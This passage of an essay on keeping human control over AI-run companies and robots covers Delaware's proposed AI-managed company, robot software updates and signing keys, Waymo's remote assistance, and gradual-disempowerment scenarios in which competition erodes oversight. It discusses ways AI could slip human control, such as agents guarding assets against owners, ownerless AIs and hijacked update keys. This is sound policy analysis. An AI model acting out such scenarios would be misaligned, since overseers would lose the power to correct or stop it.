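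If an AIC has no AI manager, the member must run the business and appoint a new AI within 30 days. After that, a creditor or a state official can ask a court to dissolve the company. A member who decides that no available agent is safe can close or sell the company, but can't keep running it indefinitely as an AIC without one. Even for 30 days, the member would need people who know how to do the work. A company can easily lack such people, as Andon Market did when the employee there couldn't sell a mug while the agent was offline.

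The draft doesn't expressly give the member a right to overrule individual decisions, but the member chooses the AI manager, can change its abilities and training, and can dissolve the company at any time. The AI manager must obey the company's operating agreement, so the member could presumably add a rule that large purchases need approval. An AIC's manager must by definition work without routine human supervision, and it is unclear how many such rules an AIC could have and still meet that requirement. The safest arrangement for the member might therefore not legally qualify as an AIC.

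### When the member has to pay

The main benefit the draft offers businesses is protection from liability. An AIC is responsible for its own debts, like any limited company. The draft also provides that if the company had adequate capital when the AI manager acted, the member is not liable merely because the company was the member's instrument or agent. The limits of this protection depend mostly on what the member did or should have known.

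| Situation | Position of the member |
|---|---|
| The AI manager makes a bad deal, and the AIC has adequate capital | Shielded |
| The AIC lacked adequate capital when the AI manager acted | A claimant can argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent |
| The member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law | Liable |
| The member allowed business outside the AIC's stated purpose, and knew or should have known | Liable |
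| The member took a payment knowing that it would leave the AIC short of capital | Must repay the excess |
| The member caused harm through its own separate conduct | Other laws may make it liable |

The draft defines a willful violation to include conduct that the member should have known was of a prohibited kind, which gives members a reason to watch what the AI manager does. The company can't use the AI manager's lack of a mind as an excuse, because the draft presumes that an agent knows whatever it can work out from its training and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If the law had applied to the vending business, the company would have found it hard to argue that nobody had intended to break the ban on onion contracts.

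The liability shield may be weaker than it looks in one respect, because the member must add money as needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the warehouse company sets up an AIC with $2 million in cash to buy spare parts, and the AI manager orders $3 million of motors that would resell for only $500,000. The AIC then has $2.5 million in assets and $3 million in debts. With minimum capital of $250,000, it is $750,000 short. Read literally, the draft would make the member supply that money, which would be enough to pay the creditors in full. But another provision says that the member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The draft doesn't explain how these two provisions fit together, so it is unclear whether the member would have to pay the $750,000.

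The member also owes the AIC loyalty and care, but this duty is weaker than it seems because only the member may sue in the AIC's name. While the company is in business, the member would have to sue itself to enforce the duty. Outsiders would have to rely on the narrower grounds in the table or on the state.

### Control up the chain

An AIC can have only one member, but that member can be a corporation with any number of shareholders. The warehouse company could put all its operations into an AIC and become its sole member. The warehouse company's 100,000 shareholders would elect its board, and the board would choose officers. The officers would choose a "member representative", who acts for the member and could appoint or replace the AI manager on the company's behalf. A shareholder who disliked how the AI manager treated drivers would have to influence it through the board, the officers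 and the representative.

The shareholders would also know less than the member, because the draft lets the member, but not its shareholders, see any record the AIC keeps. The shareholders would have to rely on what the board told them or on their ordinary rights under company law. They would, however, have two layers of protection from liability, because the AIC shields its member and the member corporation shields its shareholders. Since their vote would be weak and their losses limited, they might have little reason to ask how the AI manager was doing.

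When something goes wrong in a company with one member, regulators know exactly which organisation had the right to replace the AI manager and the duty to supply the capital. This makes responsibility easier to trace, at least as far as the parent's board. But it doesn't ensure that anyone on the board understands the system, which the philosophical accounts of control also require. A member that licenses the agent from an outside developer may be unable to use its legal right to change the agent's training.

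An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, presumably so that every chain of ownership leads to something other than an AI-managed company. But the draft doesn't expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary limited liability company that owns a second AIC. The sandbox committee could refuse this, since it approves every applicant. If AICs later became part of general law without that committee, legislators would need to add a rule against it.

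### Why test it, and who gets to see the results?

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the proposal and argue that prohibition would fail because AI agents can already make contracts and pay suppliers. They favor giving such systems a legal identity, so that claims and damages have a clear target. Otherwise, they argue, the business will move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They stress that the test is temporary, that customers must know they are dealing with an AIC, and that criminal and consumer-protection law still apply.

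The supporters have interests in the outcome. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new type of company would benefit the state's revenues. Direct revenue from AICs would be small at first. With an annual tax of $1,000 each, even 20,000 AICs would add only $20 million a year.

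Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee that studied the idea, says that AI agents are already trading while no clear party is accountable when things go wrong. His example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which he says gives agents access to its trading platforms, but a large bank is an obvious party to sue. His argument is stronger for agents with unknown or absent owners, though people who want to remain unknown have little reason to apply for a scheme that requires a name, capital and regular reports. The best case for the sandbox is the more modest one that legislators will probably have to write rules for AI-managed companies, and would write better ones after watching some operate under supervision.

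The companies in the sandbox may not be typical, though. They may test their services only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an organisation, not an individual, so Andon Market, which sells candles to passers-by, apparently couldn't take part. This protects ordinary consumers, but it means the test will produce little evidence about how AI managers treat them. An AIC may otherwise have any lawful purpose except banking. When a reporter asked whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, said "fair enough", but didn't believe a company would do it. Neither Callahan nor a colleague could predict which state rules applicants would ask to avoid.

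Public access to the results is a larger problem. Records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies this as the main question about the proposal's openness. A company may report a failure more candidly if its competitors can't read the report. But Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise a test "in daylight", and only officials could see most of the evidence. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, and could publish interim ones. Its decisions to admit or exclude companies would be final, with no appeal to a court.

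One fairly small improvement would be to require the committee to publish, for every AIC, how often people overruled the AI manager, how often it broke a rule, how long it took to stop, and how much the member spent on supervision. These figures need not reveal trade secrets. Other legislatures and the shareholders of member corporations would learn much more from them than from general categories of innovation.

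Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced the proposal as a bill. State Representative Cyndie Romer had said in the summer that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. If it passed, the sandbox would last 30 months and the act would expire after 36, unless legislators extended it.

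### Companies with no human owner

Some scholars think that people can already create a company with no human owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued this in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). A person first sets up a limited liability company as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. She then leaves, and the company continues with no members. The software isn't a legal person, but the company is, so the software can own property and make contracts through it.

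The last step is the weak point, because many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that under some of these laws the operating agreement can override the rule, and that other arrangements, such as two companies that own each other, could get around it. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that legislators never meant to allow this and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Nay, who made an argument similar to Bayern's in the journal Science in 2023, is more cautious. He and Patibanda-Sanchez write that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge, which leaves room for a court to disagree.

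Delaware's draft, by contrast, requires an AIC to dissolve if it loses its member, so somebody always has the right to close it. Membership ends on the member's death, bankruptcy or dissolution, which prevents the company from outliving its owner unnoticed. But the draft governs only companies that choose the new form. If Bayern is right about other states, anyone who finds Delaware's conditions too strict could set up an ordinary company elsewhere. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that states compete for company registrations and so have a motive to keep their rules loose. Delaware's interest in fees makes that warning more believable, although its draft is stricter than the law Bayern described.

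In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which is closer to the AIC. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear, so a victim may not know which agent caused the harm or who was behind it. An A-corp is meant to solve this by linking its agents' actions to a human owner. It would also hold assets that its agents need for their goals, which should give them a reason to keep out other agents that might waste those assets.

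This could make AI managers easier to hold to account, because they would have something to lose. But an agent with a reason to protect the company's assets from other agents might have the same reason to protect them from an owner who wanted to withdraw money or replace the management. Listing a human as the owner wouldn't settle who had effective control. Delaware's requirement that the member be able to terminate the agent addresses this more directly, provided that officials test the switch rather than accept a sworn statement.

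Owners may also want to lose their connection to an AI, and Frank Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) examines how this could happen. As long as people can trace an AI's output to its originator, Fagan favours giving the originator ownership of it, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. But the connection can break because of an accident, because the system behaves unexpectedly, or because somebody designed it to break. A company could gain from deliberately breaking the connection if the ownerless AI went on doing useful business while nobody paid its taxes or answered for its conduct.

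Fagan suggests that the law could then let whoever captures an untraceable AI keep it, and that governments or private parties could pay bounties for capturing one. This might bring abandoned systems back under somebody's formal control. But the new owner would know little about the AI's instructions, its contracts or the other software that depended on it, and would have the right to switch it off before understanding the consequences.

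## Who controls a robot after it is sold

A household can control its robot more easily than shareholders can control a company, because nobody has to win a vote and a family member can usually switch the robot off. Dispersed ownership should therefore be most likely to keep control dispersed when a million households each own a robot outright. But buyers seldom get the right to change the robot's software. The maker usually keeps that right and can use it years after the sale.

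### Who can do what

Four parties can control part of what a robot does. The owner bought it. The operator gives it tasks, and may be the owner, an employee, an AI manager or a stranger in another country. The maker writes its software. A remote service supplies something the robot needs while it works, such as maps, speech recognition or human advice. One company often fills several of these roles.

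Suppose the warehouse company bought its 400 robots outright but licenses their software, and a cloud service plans their routes. The division of powers might look like this:

| Power | Company that owns the robots | AI manager and supervisors | Maker | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Can order it | Yes | No | Can prevent it by refusing to connect |
| Stop | Can order it | Yes | Yes, through an update | Yes, by shutting down |
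| Instruct | Sets policy | Give each task | Decides which tasks the software accepts | Chooses routes |
| Update | Can delay it if the licence allows | No | Yes | Its own software only |
| Disable for good | Can scrap the robots | No | Yes, by revoking the licence | Yes, if the robots can't work without it |
| Read data | What the maker's software displays | Positions, tasks and faults | Records from every customer's robots | Whatever passes through it |

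Whoever can update a robot's software can override most other forms of control over it. A maker with this access can make the robot refuse a task, ignore a stop command from an app or send its camera images to someone else. But an update can't disable a switch that physically cuts electricity to the motors. The supervisors' stop button is therefore more reliable if it breaks a circuit than if it sends a command to the software.

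### One signature for a million robots

A robot has to reject software from strangers, so makers use digital signatures. The maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each update. Every robot holds a matching public key and uses it to check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the update since. If the check fails, the robot doesn't install the update. This blocks most attackers, but it also prevents owners from installing their own software.

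A household with such a robot can stop that one machine, but whoever holds the private key can change all of them, perhaps overnight. The key holder could be the maker's management, an employee with access, a company that buys the maker, a government that can give the maker orders, or a thief. Widely sold robots have also had security flaws that let outsiders in without the key.

There have long been more than a million robot vacuum cleaners, but humanoid robots, which could do much more harm, are far from that number. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) describes a factory that can make 10,000 of 1X's NEO humanoids in its first year. 1X aims to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. At 100,000 a year, one maker would need a decade to put a million robots into homes.

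Makers can limit accidents by releasing updates in stages. Suppose a new version goes to 10,000 of a million robots for a week, and a fault in it makes one robot in 2,000 drop what it is carrying. The maker should expect about five cases in the trial and has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. If the fault affects only one robot in 100,000, the chance of seeing it falls to about 10%, and the full release would produce about ten cases. A trial also does not protect against a change that somebody has timed to take effect after the trial ends. If a million owners each chose their own software, they would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day, but most of them would do very little testing before choosing.

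### Machines that stopped working

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm vehicles from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each, according to DW. Farm Equipment (2022), citing a CNN report, puts their total value at almost $5 million and says GPS tracked some of them to Chechnya. They were of little use there because somebody had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment says the Ukrainian dealership locked them, but The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* notes that the reports didn't specify who did it.

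A lock of this kind works without the consent of whoever has the machine. Few people would object to its use on stolen tractors, but a maker or dealer could also use it against a farmer in a payment dispute, or in a country that had fallen out with the maker's government.

People who legally own a machine can still lose the use of it if the company behind it ends a service the machine depends on, whether by choice or for lack of money. In 2016 Nest, a sister company of Google, chose to end the service behind Revolv, a $300 hub that controlled lights and locks in people's homes, and the hubs stopped working. In December 2024 the American start-up Embodied ran out of money and warned that its $800 children's robot, Moxie, would soon stop working because it needed the company's servers to hold conversations. Embodied later released software that let owners with technical skills run their own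 server.

### The people behind the robots

Some household robots also depend on remote staff. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) offered 1X's humanoid for $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised that its abilities would grow with every software update. If the robot doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported that the robot did nothing autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

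Buyers have to accept that operators can see into their homes. 1X says it needs this access to collect training data. The Jerusalem Post reports that an app lets the owner decide when an operator may take over, which tasks to do and which rooms to avoid. The system can also blur people in the operator's view. These settings give the owner real control over an individual operator, but less control over 1X, which writes and updates the software they run in.

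Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoid robots to clean selected customers' homes for $30 an hour. Its chief executive told ABC News that AI can't yet run a humanoid without human help, so every robot has its own remote operator, who works at a central site and whom AI assists (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). The operator also decides when the robot may do a task alone, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). Customers choose the appointment but not how much of the work the operator does remotely.

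Employing one operator per robot is expensive. If 10,000 household robots each needed an hour of remote operation a day, the maker would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. As the software improves, makers will want each person to look after more machines, as already happens with robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. With more than 400,000 rides a week, that leaves less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride.

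Waymo's remote assistants answer its cars' requests for advice but don't steer them. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and none of the other driverless-vehicle companies that US senator Edward Markey questioned used remote staff abroad. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team based in the United States could move a stopped car. Markey's office (2026) called the remote operators' role important and little understood, and he asked federal regulators to investigate.

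### The San Francisco power cut

A small team can look after a large fleet as long as the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo eventually suspended service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

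During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). At a hearing in March, a city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of separate cars may have been lower because one car could stop several times. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases.

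If each confirmation took a minute, 70 assistants could answer 70 requests a minute. If 500 cars sent requests at the same moment, the last car in the queue would wait about seven minutes, even if no car in any other city needed help.

Waymo owns its cars, so the power cut didn't take control away from any buyer. But if 1,000 people had each owned one of the cars, much the same would have happened, because all the cars would have run the same software and waited in the same queue. An owner sitting in her car could have driven it away only if the car was designed to allow it.

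Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending every car an update with more information about outages, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. The update should prevent the same jam by making the cars rely less on human confirmation. It also shows the main advantage of central control, which is that one company can correct a fault much faster than 1,000 separate owners could.

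### What the law gives the owner

From 9 December 2026, European law will tie a maker's liability more closely to the control it keeps. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. According to the directive's preamble, software is a product and anyone who provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

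The directive defines "manufacturer's control" to include updates, added components and modifications that the maker supplies or authorises, as well as the mere ability to supply updates, directly or through another company. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update within its control. So if an update makes a three-year-old robot grip too hard and break someone's wrist, the maker can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. It also can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. If the maker fails to disclose evidence that a court has required, the court must presume a defect unless the maker proves otherwise, which helps a claimant who can't inspect the software.

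These rules give makers a strong reason to use their power carefully, but they don't give owners any of that power. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under them. If an update ruined all 400 of the warehouse's robots, the company would have to rely on its contract or other laws, though a supervisor injured by a robot could claim under the directive.

The directive might also discourage alternatives to the maker's software. A firm that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control, then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer, though the firm can avoid liability for defects in parts that its modification didn't affect. This is fair, since whoever rewrites a robot's braking software should be responsible for the brakes, but a small repair business may not be able to afford the liability.

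The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. A user can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent repairer. The right covers sensor readings more clearly than information the maker's software derives from them, so an owner might learn where her robot went but not why. Access to the data also doesn't entitle her to change the robot's instructions.

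Right-to-repair laws give owners a little more control. Since July 2026, an EU directive has restricted makers' use of software to obstruct repairs, but it covers only listed products, such as washing machines and phones, and the list doesn't include humanoid robots. Since 2024, Colorado has required makers of farm machinery to provide owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and software for repairs. Such laws help owners repair broken machines, but generally don't entitle them to keep an old version of the software or install a rival's.

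### Fast fixes and local control

Suppose a software fault in a million household robots injures 100 people a month. If the maker can fix every robot within a week, the fault injures at most about 23 more people. If owners have to install the fix themselves, and the share who have done so rises steadily to half over three months, the fault injures about 225 people in that time and remains in half a million robots. Most families won't study a household robot's release notes, so central updates by the maker are much better for fixing ordinary faults.

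The comparison changes if the update itself is dangerous. Suppose a bad update injures one person for every 1,000 robots that receive it before the maker withdraws it. Installing it automatically on every robot would injure 1,000 people, compared with 100 if only a tenth of owners had installed it by then. On these invented figures, central updating prevents about 200 injuries with each good fix and causes 900 extra with each bad update. It prevents more injuries than it causes if there are at least five such fixes for every bad update, and a competent maker should do much better than that. But the calculation assumes that the maker wants to withdraw the bad update, so a good safety record offers little reassurance if a hostile government or a thief controls the private key.

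Owners could keep most of the benefit of central updates with less of this risk. At a minimum, they need an off-switch that works without a network, an app or the robot's main software, and that leaves the robot in a safe position. Jang and colleagues put NEO's weight at 66 pounds and its carrying capacity at 55, so cutting its power on the stairs could hurt someone. A small separate controller that the maker couldn't alter remotely could make the robot put down its load and sit before the power went off. A stopped robot can also be dangerous outdoors, as fire crews stuck behind Waymo cars found, so people nearby need a safe way to move it.

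An off-switch doesn't help an owner who needs the robot to keep working. A farmer who distrusts an update in harvest week can't realistically refuse it if refusing disables her tractor. Her consent means little unless the old version keeps working, including without the maker's servers where that is technically possible. Safety fixes could install unless the owner refused, while new abilities and new uses of camera images could wait until she agreed. Even if only one owner in 20 refused an update that turned out to be malicious, 50,000 of a million robots would still be running the old version.

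However, refusing a safety fix can endanger other people. Under the new liability directive, an owner who refused a fix and was then hurt might receive less compensation if a court found her partly at fault, but that wouldn't protect a visitor. There is a good case for making fixes to serious faults compulsory, provided someone other than the maker decides which faults are serious.

Robots could accept an update to a whole fleet only if several organisations had signed it. The maker, two testing laboratories, a safety regulator and an owners' association might each hold a key, with any three of the five able to approve an update. A thief would have to steal three keys, and no single organisation could block a fix. If the maker went bankrupt, the other key holders could approve updates from a successor. But the approvers would have to do their own tests, because if they all relied on the maker's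 report, the extra signatures would add no independent check. They might also stop reading closely if they had to approve every trivial change, as people do with AI agents' requests, so minor corrections might need only the maker's signature.

Urgent faults need a faster procedure. The maker could be allowed to lower the robots' maximum speed and force without anyone else's approval, through settings separate from the rest of the software. The old limits would return after two weeks unless two other approvers agreed to keep the new ones. Someone who took control of the maker could still use this power to make every robot extremely slow, but not to give the robots a new purpose.

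## Whether competition pushes owners to give up control

The argument for dispersed ownership assumes that owners can keep supervising and overruling their machines without serious loss. Competition is the main reason to doubt this, because a company that stops its AI manager to check its decisions may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Households face less pressure, since one that switches off its robot for a day loses only a day's housework.

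### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this doubt. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less, without any sudden seizure of power. The paper also covers culture and government, but its argument about the economy is most relevant to owners.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and their choice of employer. But Kulveit and colleagues think the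 dependence on human work matters more, and is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

AI could remove companies' dependence on human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, people will have fewer other jobs to move to. Wages would shrink as a share of income, strikes would be less effective, and a company that does something shameful would no longer have trouble finding staff.

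Competition favours the companies that delegate most to AI. AI managers can decide faster than people and work at all hours, and a company can run as many copies of them as it can pay for. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes raise the cost of human staff, but few equivalents apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can't compete at all. Companies and workers will also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. A warehouse, for example, would not train anyone to succeed its last dispatcher who can spot an absurd route.

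If each owner does what makes sense given what other owners are doing, people can lose control even though nobody plots it and every AI obeys. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

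Governments could intervene, but companies that profit from automation will use some of the profit to lobby against it. Redistribution also has a drawback, because a government that taxes AI companies to pay its citizens an income needs those citizens less, much as governments with large oil revenues need their taxpayers less. Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because a company gains more by evading a rule that costs it more.

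### Companies that trade with one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined where such competition might lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software firms sell an assistant that advises managers, and managers find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, start trading with each other because they can close deals faster than companies run by people. Together with factories that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

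The web of companies sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that it harms them. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too much to shut it down. Its activity gradually destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need to survive.

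Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business until the others relax theirs. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where one person can wander off without changing where the group is going. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer.

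Trade between companies isn't a bad sign in itself. A steel mill may never sell to a household, but it still serves households if people buy cars made with its steel. The production web becomes dangerous when companies reinvest everything and their owners can't take money out, so the chain of trade no longer ends with people. It isn't obvious why an AI manager that works for its shareholders would let that happen.

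Boards might give up their chances to object. Suppose the warehouse's AI manager at first asks the board before signing any long contract. Rivals sign in seconds, so the board drops the requirement for contracts under $1 million, then under $10 million, then altogether. The AI manager obeys throughout, and may even warn the board that it will make more choices the directors dislike. Every board in the industry might prefer that all of them keep the requirement, but none wants to be the only one that does.

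### Two companies, one with human review

How far a company falls behind by keeping human review depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One pays people to review its AI manager's decisions and grows by 20% a year, while the other has no such review and grows by 25%. After t years, the faster company's share of their combined size is 1/(1 + 0.96ᵗ), where 0.96 is 1.20/1.25. That share is 60% after ten years, 69% after 20 and 98% after a century.

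After 20 years, the slower company is 38 times its original size, and its owners are much richer than when they started. They are behind only in comparison with the faster company, which is 87 times its original size. This calculation leaves out the danger that the larger company might use its size to undercut the smaller one and drive it out of business.

A gap of five percentage points is also large. It leaves the slower company 4% smaller at the end of each year than it would otherwise have been. The warehouse's two supervisors would cost far less than that, unless thousands of parcels had to wait for their approval. Other assumptions give quite different results:

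| Assumption | Growth with review | Growth without review | Share of the company without review after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 25% | 69% |
| Review is much cheaper | 24.5% | 25% | 52% |
| One error halves the company without review | 20% | 25%, apart from the error | 53% |
| Two such errors | 20% | 25%, apart from the errors | 36% |
| That company pays for half the harm it does to others | 20% | 22% | 58% |
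| It pays for all the harm | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| A rule makes both companies review | 20% | Not allowed | Both hold 50% |

The faster company doubles in size relative to the slower one about every 17 years, so a mistake that halved its size every 17 years would cancel its advantage. Bankruptcies make the harm from mistakes harder to see. Suppose 100 companies review their AI managers' decisions and 100 don't, and each company without review has a 6% chance each year of making a mistake that bankrupts it. After 20 years, only about 29 of the companies without review survive, and the companies with review hold 60% of the combined size. But each survivor without review is more than twice as large as any company with review, so an investor who studied only the surviving companies would conclude that review was a waste of money.

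Whether review is worth its cost also depends on how many mistakes it catches. If it prevented every such mistake, it would pay for itself once the chance of bankruptcy without it exceeded 4% a year. If reviewers caught only about one mistake in seven, as the testers who approved Claude Code's commands did, that chance would have to exceed 23%. Competition might then eliminate a kind of oversight that wasn't worth its cost, while companies with cheaper and better checks survived.

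When a mistake hurts outsiders, the company pays for the harm only if the law requires it to. The liability rows in the table assume that skipping review causes harm equal to 6% of the company's size each year, and that review would prevent it. Review is then more profitable only if the company has to pay for more than five-sixths of the harm. That share is hard to reach, because many victims never sue and, without a capital requirement like Delaware's, a company may be unable to pay those who do.

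A rule that binds both companies keeps their shares equal, but at these growth rates, after 20 years each would be less than half the size it could have been. Countries would be tempted to reject the rule just as companies would. If countries with a tenth of the world economy rejected it, and the same growth rates applied, they would hold 20% of the world economy after 20 years and more than half after 54. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be the ones whose people have the least control. But the other countries would have plenty of time to respond, for example by refusing imports from companies without human review. Such a large growth advantage would also be unlikely to last for decades if others could learn to do the same checks more cheaply.

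In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out this kind of resistance, because all their feedback loops make the problem worse and their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it happens, and those reactions could slow, reverse or split the trend. He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But opposition can fail, and a frightened government may decide to automate faster than its rivals. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he expects politicians to promise human oversight and then find that competition prevents them from keeping the promise.

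### Owners who stop watching

An owner who gives up supervision may still keep her property and its income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that a person could compete by letting her AI systems make as much money as possible for her without oversight. Competition doesn't require the AI to own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, cheap copying might push those wages down to the cost of keeping the systems running, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critique accepts that a few people might end up with most of the wealth, but questions whether everyone would lose power.

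This may protect an owner's income, but her control depends on the AI doing what she would want when she isn't watching it. The critique is optimistic that it would, provided developers solve the problem of aligning AI with people's intentions. A well-aligned AI could carry out its owner's wishes better than she could herself, and warn her truthfully if she was about to lose her position. The critique's guess is that everyone losing power despite such alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

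Mowshowitz is less hopeful. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that the economist Tyler Cowen wrongly assumes that people will own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their AI systems act autonomously because that is more efficient, and he thinks owners who refuse will lose out to them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem from a careers charity, gives the example of a board that rejects its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. The directors have the legal right to overrule the AI, but the financial loss may be too great for them to use it.

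### Why owning capital might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital won't preserve people's power during rapid technological growth. His main example is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution, and so seemed ideally placed to profit from canals, factories and railways. By Millidge's account, it had become at best a minor force within 100 to 200 years.

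Part of his explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land had produced a steady income for centuries, but a factory could earn far more from a small plot. A family with thousands of acres had no particular skill at running a cotton mill, and selling an estate to buy one was risky. In an economy run by AI, warehouses and delivery vans might similarly lose importance relative to computing power, AI models and robot factories.

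Owners could protect themselves by buying a share of everything, but that is difficult because index funds buy shares in established companies, while much of the growth may happen in new ones that ordinary savers can't yet buy into, such as Anthropic before November 2026. Suppose a group of savers owns all of today's economy, worth 100 units and growing by 5% a year, but none of a new industry that starts at one unit and grows by 40% a year. After 20 years, the savers' property is worth 265 units and the new industry 837. The savers are more than two and a half times as rich as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 99% to 24%.

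Owners also lose value to people who know more than they do. A landlord knew roughly what a field could yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. He couldn't tell what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory's owner kept much of the gain. Shareholders have the same trouble judging what founders and managers could earn for them, and they might find it even harder to judge this for an AI manager.

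Millidge argues that even small losses add up, because each round of growth dilutes the original owners' share. This is true, but how quickly they add up depends on their size. Owners would lose half their share after 69 rounds if they lost 1% of it in each round, but after only seven if they lost 10%. Millidge thinks established owners capture less than half the value of new growth, which would reduce their share quickly.

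It also matters who receives the value that leaks from shareholders. In the Industrial Revolution, other people received it. AI systems can't legally own property in their own names, so most of it now goes to founders, managers and AI suppliers. This may concentrate wealth, but the wealth stays with humans. People as a whole would lose out only if legislators let AI systems own property, somebody succeeded in setting up companies without human owners, or AI managers spent their companies' money on aims that no human owner shares.

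### What happened to the aristocrats

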